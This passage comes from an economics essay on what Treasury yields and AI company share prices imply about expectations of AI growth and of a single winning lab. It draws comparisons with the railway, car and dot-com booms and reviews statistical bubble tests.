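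Households therefore compete to be rich when AI arrives. Money they lend doesn't count towards k, so they will lend only at an interest rate high enough to make up for falling behind other households. The table shows interest rates in the model's first year, using Ajeya Cotra's and Metaculus's forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the model, growth jumps to 30 percent a year after AI arrives.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
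|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

The race raises rates far more than the concentration of its rewards does. Moving from no race to a proportional one (λ = 1) adds 7 to 13 percentage points to the one-year rate, while concentrating the rewards further, by raising λ from 1 to 4, adds only one or two points. Even if bond yields did behave this way, they would be a poor measure of how unequal an outcome investors expected.

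The model's high rates depend on counting capital, but not bonds, towards a household's share. If bonds also counted, lenders would not fall behind, and the bond rate would equal the return on capital, which declines as people save more. In practice, an investor can sell a Treasury bond and buy AI shares the next day, so holding the bond does not put them far behind. Households in the model also save about 80 percent of income at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real Treasury yields have stayed far below the rates that such a race would produce, and they fell around the AI releases that should have made it more urgent.

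### More saving by workers or by the rich

Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted, reaches the opposite conclusion because many people in its model live on their wages and own no risky assets, so they cannot join the race. When AI threatens their wages, they save more in safe assets, which pushes the safe interest rate down to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even when businesses adopt AI quickly. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca considers the two papers compatible because together they show the range of outcomes that theory allows.

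On this account, Andrews and Farboodi's estimated 0.049-point fall in expected growth would apply to the consumption of people who buy safe bonds rather than to the whole economy. Total growth could still rise if the extra income went to others. The investment firm PIMCO offers a similar explanation. It thinks share prices imply that a narrow group of capital owners will receive most of the gains, and that workers worried about their jobs will save more. It also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for a long time. If so, expected growth would need to fall by only about half as much to explain the drop in yields.

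Caballero gives the extra saving to the rich instead. In his model, AI does work that people used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, and they save a larger part of their wealth as they get richer. Once the economy has settled, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capital owners' wealth, ρ is how strongly they prefer having things sooner, and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. More wealth means a lower rate. Wages don't fall in this model, even though workers' share of income does, so yields can drop without anyone expecting to become poorer. Caballero reads the fall around model releases as investors learning that the economy is heading for a richer and lower-rate destination.

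The timing in his model fits the bond data less well. In the model, rates rise during the building boom and fall only later, so good news about AI should raise short-term yields, or at least lower them less than long-term ones. Around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation-protected yields fell most at the shortest maturities in their data, which start at two years. Central banks strongly influence rates at those maturities, so this is evidence against the timing rather than against the idea that rich savers lower yields.

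### Safer government debt

Treasury yields might also fall because investors expect the US government to be better able to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and spend only $43 billion less on mandatory programs. Incomes that rise faster than inflation push people into higher tax brackets, while pensions already being paid rise only with prices.

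They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, and would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. Around an earlier sample of 17 model releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. By their arithmetic, a typical release would need to raise expected growth by only a little more than 0.01 points to explain that fall. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a similar fall in yields implies that expected growth is 0.049 points lower, so the same market reaction could reflect a small rise in expected growth or a larger drop.

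If US debt had become safer, credit default swaps on it should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that US swap prices mostly moved as they would around random dates. Companies don't collect taxes, so their borrowing costs should also have risen relative to the government's. The gap did widen, but around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back, where safer US debt would not explain it. Neither check is conclusive, since news about AI also changes the risk of the companies in the comparison.

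The size of the fall is another difficulty. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) estimated that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1 percent of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. A 9-point fall would then correspond to a lasting improvement of about 1.3 percent of GDP from each release, and 17 releases would improve the budget by more than 20 percent of GDP, more than the federal government collects in tax. Investors may respond more strongly to news about growth than to the cost estimates for new legislation that the paper studied, but the gap is very large.

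Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that Congress could give the windfall away through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, warns that a shift of income from workers to owners of capital could also lower average tax rates. In Kung, Lustig and Paron's account, revenue grows faster than the economy because wages rise into higher tax brackets, so the effect would weaken if AI's gains arrived as company profits.

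### If one company takes the gains

None of these explanations involves rival AI labs. Extending them to a winner-take-all outcome requires assuming who owns the winner and who buys from it.

Suppose again that the prize for labs A and B averages $3 trillion if one lab wins it, and that competition would pass a third of that to customers through lower prices. Customers who own equal parts of both labs would receive the whole $3 trillion whether one lab won or both shared the market. If they set bond yields, yields would not depend on the number of winners. But customers who own no part of either lab would gain $1 trillion from a shared market and nothing from a sole winner. If they set bond yields, a higher chance of a sole winner would make them expect to be poorer, and yields would fall.

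Even then, an observer could not work out the chance of a sole winner from the yield. If these bond buyers went from being certain of a shared market to seeing a 50 percent chance of a sole winner, their expected gain would halve to $0.5 trillion. It would also halve if they stayed certain of a shared market but expected a prize half as large.

The table sets out what each explanation implies. The columns on closed releases and on a sole winner are extensions of the published arguments.

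| Explanation | Yields after news of faster AI | Closed releases compared with open ones | Yields if a sole winner becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth or more danger, shared by all | Rise | Same, unless openness changes growth or danger | No change |
| Race to own AI | Rise | Rise more | Rise slightly, if fewer people own the winner |
| Workers save more | Fall | Fall more | Fall, if savers don't own the winner |
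| Rich owners save more | Rise at first, fall later | Fall more in the long run | Fall, if profits are larger or fewer people own them |
| Safer government debt | Fall | About the same | Fall less, if the winner's profits bear little tax |
| Observed | Fall | Closed fell, open rose | Not tested |

Treasury yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones. This pattern counts most clearly against the race to own AI, which predicts that yields rise after closed releases. Safer government debt can explain the fall after closed releases but not the rise after open ones. Extra saving, by workers or by the rich, fits both results, but the bond data can't reliably distinguish saving by workers from saving by the rich. The data also can't rule out the simpler possibility that investors associate open-weight models with faster growth, or with more danger because users can remove the safeguards.

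The number of winners is even harder to test, because a closed release is good for closed labs in general. Yields could fall after a closed release whether investors expected one lab or four to keep the profits. A better test would compare releases that extended the leader's advantage with releases that let a rival catch up. Björkegren came closest to this when he sorted releases by their distance from the best model available at the time, and he found no consistent difference in how yields moved. But he pooled open and closed models, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. His sorting also doesn't separate leaders from rivals, because a new model at the frontier may come from the existing leader or from a lab that has just overtaken it.

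## Whether prices picked the winners in earlier technology booms

Nobody can yet check AI company prices against the outcome of the race between labs. Earlier technology booms are over, so historians can compare what investors paid with the profits that followed. Investors in those booms had to judge whether the technology would matter and which companies, if any, would keep the gains.

### British railways in the 1840s

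Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and by January 1843 the *Railway Times*, a weekly newspaper, listed share prices for 64 railways. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell 2010) uses those prices to build an index of established railways. The index rose 72 percent to a peak in August 1845, while an index of twenty large companies in other industries rose 15 percent. By the end of 1850 the railway index had fallen 58 percent from its peak and was well below its starting point.

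Investors were right that railways would matter. Passenger and goods receipts on the ten largest lines each rose by more than 40 percent between 1843 and 1846. The established companies' dividends, as a share of the money shareholders had paid in, rose from 4.3 percent to 7.2 percent in July 1847, then fell to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850, although receipts kept growing. The network had expanded so much that running costs and newly issued shares left less for each shareholder.

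Competition explains much of the expansion. By some estimates, promoters announced more than a thousand new railways in 1845. Parliament passed 263 Acts for new railway companies in 1846, and about a third of the authorised mileage was never built, according to *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*. Established companies responded by proposing new routes and merging with other lines. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, Campbell and Turner argue that this was a deliberate strategy to protect their positions, not bad management. Shareholders still lost heavily. Mergers and takeovers had reduced the 64 railways to 27 by the end of 1850.

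Campbell also tested whether prices distinguished between companies. For each of 417 weeks, he compared about 40 companies using an equation of the form

P/Z = a + b (D/Z) + c G + d R + controls for risk

Here P is the share price, Z is the money paid in per share, D is the dividend, and G is the growth in dividends over the following periods. R is 1 for a railway and 0 for any other company, so d is the extra price investors paid for railway shares. Without G, railways looked significantly overpriced in 31 to 110 of the weeks, depending on the form of the equation. With several periods of G included, they did not look overpriced in any week. Companies with higher share prices also tended to raise their dividends more afterwards.

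The test is fairly good evidence that investors could tell the stronger established railways from the weaker ones. But it leaves out the railways that promoters announced during the boom, which probably included the worst bets. It also uses dividend growth that investors could not yet see, so it shows that prices were consistent with later dividends, not that investors had good reasons for those prices. With only about 40 companies a week, it could easily miss moderate overpricing.

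### American cars

The American car industry came much closer to a winner-take-all outcome. The economist Steven Klepper counted more than 250 carmakers in 1909 and fewer than ten in 1941. By then, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold the great majority of American cars.

Share prices could not have identified Ford as the early leader of the American car industry, because its shares did not trade publicly. Ford made about half of all American cars in the early 1920s, but Henry Ford and his family had bought out the other shareholders in 1919, and the public could not buy shares until 1956. Chrysler did not exist until 1925. General Motors was publicly traded, but it overtook Ford only in the late 1920s, after its founder, William Durant, had lost control of the company in 1910 and again in 1920.

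Investors who picked the winning company could still lose most of their money. General Motors shares fell from $73 in September 1929 to $8 in July 1932, although the company remained the country's largest car maker. The whole stock market lost about 80 percent after inflation in those three years, so the fall in General Motors shares is little evidence that investors doubted its lead.

Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, found that companies that listed between 1918 and 1934, when cars and electricity were spreading, later did much better as a group than those that listed just before or after. By 1998 the 1920s entrants were worth nearly $1.5 trillion, almost as much as the 1970s entrants, although total investment was nearly four times as large in the 1970s. Jovanovic presumes that the 1970s investment went disproportionately to older companies, so the comparison may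 overstate the 1920s group's advantage. Shares were somewhat overvalued in the 1920s, but mainly those of older companies. Investors therefore seem to have been too cautious about newcomers in general, which is a different mistake from backing the wrong newcomer.

### The internet around 2000

The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Companies that did most of their business online rose and fell much further. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson found that shares in about 400 of them rose more than tenfold in the two years to February 2000 and lost nearly all of that gain by the end of 2000.

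The table compares four well-known companies at their peaks with what followed. The values for March 2026 come from Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*

| Company | Value at peak | Value divided by yearly sales | Fall from peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $615 billion (December 1999) | 27 | About 65% | Regained its peak share price in 2016; worth $3.02 trillion in March 2026 |
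| Cisco | $555 billion (March 2000) | 29 | Nearly 90% | Regained its peak share price in December 2025, when it was worth about $317 billion |
| Yahoo | $125 billion (January 2000) | 210 | Over 90% | Sold its main business for about $4.5 billion in 2017 |
| Amazon | $36 billion (December 1999) | 22 | About 95% | Regained its peak share price in 2009; worth $2.30 trillion in March 2026 |

Investors were right about the internet and Microsoft, though Microsoft's shares took 16 years to regain their peak. They were badly wrong about the relative value of the other three companies. At their peaks, Cisco accounted for about 42 percent of the four companies' combined value and Amazon for less than 3 percent. Amazon is now worth about seven times as much as Cisco. Cisco sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, and traffic grew enormously, but most of the profit went to companies that used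 the network.

Of the four companies, Yahoo was the most expensive relative to its sales and did worst, while Amazon was the cheapest and did best. Four companies chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule, but they show that a very high price did not mean investors had found the winner.

Google had no share price in 2000. It was founded in 1998 and listed in August 2004 at a value of about $23 billion. In March 2026 its parent, Alphabet, was worth $3.71 trillion, more than Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia was worth even more, at $4.49 trillion. Its shares had been listed since January 1999, so investors could have bought them at the peak of the boom, but they knew the company as a maker of graphics chips for video games.

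### A boom and bust without irrationality

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that stock prices can rise fourfold and then collapse even when investors make no mistakes. In their model, a new technology appears and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small companies use it while the rest of the economy keeps its old methods. Investors learn from the small companies' results, and the whole economy switches if the technology looks good enough. When the technology first appears, the chance of that switch is about 2 percent.

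At this stage, uncertainty raises the small companies' share prices, because growth compounds. A company certain to grow 10 percent a year will be 2.6 times as large after ten years. If it is instead equally likely to grow at zero or 20 percent a year, it will be 3.6 times as large on average. Investors demand little compensation for the uncertainty, because they can diversify the risk away and these companies are a tiny part of their wealth.

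The risk changes as the switch becomes likely. Everyone's income will soon depend on the same uncertain technology, so the new companies' shares will do worst in futures where investors are poor and value a dollar most. Diversification no longer helps, and investors pay less for the same expected profits. In the model, uncertainty multiplies the new companies' price by

exp(½A²σ²) if the technology stays small, or exp(½A²(1 − 2γ)σ²) if the whole economy adopts it.

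σ is the standard deviation of investors' estimate of the yearly productivity gain, A is larger when the technology has more years left to work, and γ is risk aversion. Suppose A is 18, σ is 3.5 percentage points and γ is 4, which are close to the values in Pástor and Veronesi's simulations. Uncertainty then raises the price by 22 percent if the technology stays small and cuts it by 75 percent if everyone adopts it.

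Good news about a new technology pushes share prices up at first, because it raises expected profits. Later it pushes them down, because it spreads the technology's risk to the whole economy, and investors never expect this fall. Most new technologies are never widely adopted, and shares in companies developing them don't follow this pattern. Historians see a bubble in every technological revolution partly because they study only the technologies that succeeded.

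The internet data fit the model fairly well. The Nasdaq index's beta, its sensitivity to the rest of the market, rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in 2002. The index's ratio of share price to accounting value fell from 8.5 to 3.2 in 2.7 years, and the model produces a fall of similar size and speed. American railroad shares fell 58 percent between June 1853 and October 1857, compared with 34 percent for other shares, as the railroads were becoming the dominant form of transport.

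Pástor and Veronesi date the internet's adoption to 2002 largely because share prices stopped falling then, so their evidence from prices is partly circular. Faster productivity growth after 2002 is more independent support. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence that a rising chance of large-scale adoption explained the British railway boom and bust. Falling dividends are a simpler explanation there.

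Pástor and Veronesi treat all the new companies as one group, so their model can't show which of them will win. Applied to AI, the model implies that investors could still protect themselves against backing the wrong lab by owning several, but that this would not help if AI as a whole disappointed. If this mechanism caused a fall, the prices of rival labs would drop together, perhaps just as AI was proving its worth. Such a fall would not show that AI had failed or that investors had misjudged which lab would lead.

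### Winners that had not yet listed

The American stock market fell steeply in the early 1970s and stayed low for about a decade. Its total value dropped from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that investors had foreseen the computer age and concluded that the profits would go to companies that were still private or did not yet exist, rather than to the large companies of the day. On this account, prices fell at once because investors marked down the old companies before they could buy shares in the new ones.

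Later events fit this account. Microsoft did not go public until 1986, and companies already trading in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in the market's value between 1981 and 1996. Jovanovic adds that shares in industries that relied heavily on information technology fell most in 1973 and 1974, and that small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. He rejects the usual explanation for the fall, higher oil prices, because oil was a small part of companies' costs and oil-intensive industries fell no more than others.

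It is harder to believe that investors foresaw all this as early as 1973. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) dated the decline to the late 1960s, whereas an earlier version of Hobijn and Jovanovic's paper assumes that investors anticipated the revolution by early 1973. An explanation is difficult to refute if its dates can shift by several years to match a fall in prices. Still, the argument shows how investors could be right about a technology, and about existing companies losing, without any price identifying a winner. It also suggests that a falling market can reflect expectations of rapid progress. Kogan and colleagues make a related point about gains that go to innovators whose future ideas nobody can buy.

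### How few companies produce most of the gains

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, measured how much wealth 29,081 American companies created for their shareholders between 1926 and 2025, beyond what the same money would have earned in short-term government bonds. The total was $91 trillion. Half of it came from 46 companies, and all of it from 1,082, fewer than 4 percent of the companies. The rest together did no better than the bonds, and 59 percent did worse. The median share lost 6.9 percent over its life on the market.

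The gains have become more concentrated. Through 2016, 89 companies had produced half of the total. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 companies produced half of the $48 trillion in gains, and Nvidia produced 9 percent. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon account for 21 percent of the century's gains.

These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show that individual industries usually end with one winner. The five leading companies compete in some markets, such as cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google all earn large profits. Each is also especially strong in a particular market, as Google is in search. The internet therefore produced several big winners, some of them close to monopolies in their own markets.

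Chance alone can also concentrate value in a few companies. Suppose a thousand companies start at the same value and have the same expected return, and each one's shares move independently with a volatility of 40 percent a year. After 20 years, the ten largest would typically hold about 30 percent of the total value, and the median company would be worth a fifth of the average. Nobody could have picked the ten in advance, and every starting price would have been fair. Bessembinder's results are therefore weak evidence that investors overlooked clues, though they are strong evidence that investors rarely know the biggest winners early, since a fully expected success would already be in the price.

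### Bubble tests on AI shares

By March 2026 the technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) were worth $20.5 trillion, roughly a third of the S&P 500. The ten largest companies in the index made up about 40 percent of it at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak in 2000. Share prices are also high relative to profits. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes strategists at Panmure Liberum, who put the ratio of the S&P 500's price to its average earnings over the previous ten years at 32.6 in 1929, 44.2 in 2000 and 41.0 in mid-2026. This ratio reflects how much profit investors expect from companies in total, regardless of how they expect it to be divided.

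Economists have tried to test statistically whether AI shares are in a bubble. The usual method estimates

x(t) = μ + δ x(t − 1) + u(t)

where x(t) is the share price on day t and u(t) is the day's news. The actual tests also include recent price changes. If δ is 1, the price wanders without any tendency to accelerate. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, which economists call explosive behaviour.

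Sarkar and Wells adapted the test to allow for shares becoming more volatile during a boom, because the older version finds a bubble in almost every large technology company. They found explosive behaviour in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, and in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron from autumn 2025 until their data end in 2026. They found none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although the same test does find it there from 1995 to 2000. The results for single companies are not very secure, since only Micron, of the twelve companies tested, had a 95 percent confidence interval for δ entirely above 1.

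Prices can also grow explosively without a bubble. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a bubble-free economy in which a new technology raises dividends for a while. A standard test wrongly found a bubble in at least 93 percent of the simulations. The researchers then removed the part of the Nasdaq's price that productivity, computer investment and patents could explain. Explosive behaviour remained only from December 1999 to March 2000 in the dot-com period, and none remained in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025. But a boom can itself raise investment and patenting, so the adjustment may remove some of a real bubble. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the AI result as a limit on the size of any bubble, not proof that there isn't one.

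The two studies agree about the index but disagree about individual companies, because Chen and colleagues found leftover explosive behaviour in Tesla and Apple. The signal for Alphabet began in October 2025, shortly before Gemini 3 changed many investors' minds about which company was ahead. A change of leader would produce a burst in one company's price without a burst in the index, but a series of good earnings reports could do the same.

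*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews valuation models, tests for explosive prices, measures of hype and other methods, but makes no new estimates. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, and that the private labs and thinly profitable application companies are more exposed than the leading chip makers. It also cites research on earlier industry booms, which found that steep rises in share prices make a crash more likely but don't reliably lead to low average returns. Buying every company in a boom has therefore had better results than the most famous crashes suggest.

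The strongest parallel with the railways may be the spending. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggested in its 2026 annual report (quoted on DSHR's Blog) that companies are racing to build data centres partly because they expect a few companies to dominate. It warned that the race could reduce the industry's combined gain. If that happened, investors could be right that few companies would win and still lose money, much as shareholders in the established railways did.

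### Where the parallel with AI fails

Three of the four leading American labs now have a share price, Anthropic directly and Google and xAI through their parent companies. Investors could not buy Microsoft in 1973 or Google in 2000. AI's eventual winner is therefore more likely to have a share price already, although it could still be OpenAI or a company not yet founded. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and DeepSeek in 2023. New labs need far more money than Google did in 1998, but DeepSeek's progress shows that a latecomer can still get close to the leaders.

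The labs are also much larger than the internet's winners were at the same stage. Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.49 trillion at listing was about 40 times Amazon's value at its 1999 peak. Amazon's value has since risen more than sixtyfold, and a similar rise would make Anthropic worth over $90 trillion, about as much wealth as Bessembinder found all American companies had created in a century. Investors can't have underestimated Anthropic as badly as they did Amazon, so any large mistake is more likely to be an overestimate.

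Size hasn't prevented further gains so far. Bessembinder called SpaceX's first days as a public company a case study in the recent high returns of extraordinarily large firms (reprinted in W. P. Carey School of Business, *Best investments over the last 100 years?*, 2026). The labs also have far more revenue than most dot-com companies did. Anthropic's listing price was about 22 times its annualised sales, the same multiple as Amazon's at its peak and about a tenth of Yahoo's.

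Hobijn and Jovanovic believe investors expected newcomers to replace the large companies of the 1970s. If investors expected the same of today's AI labs, they would probably not pay 22 times sales for Anthropic, so its price is reasonable evidence that they expect at least some of the present leaders to last. The price doesn't show whether they expect one of those labs to survive or all of them.
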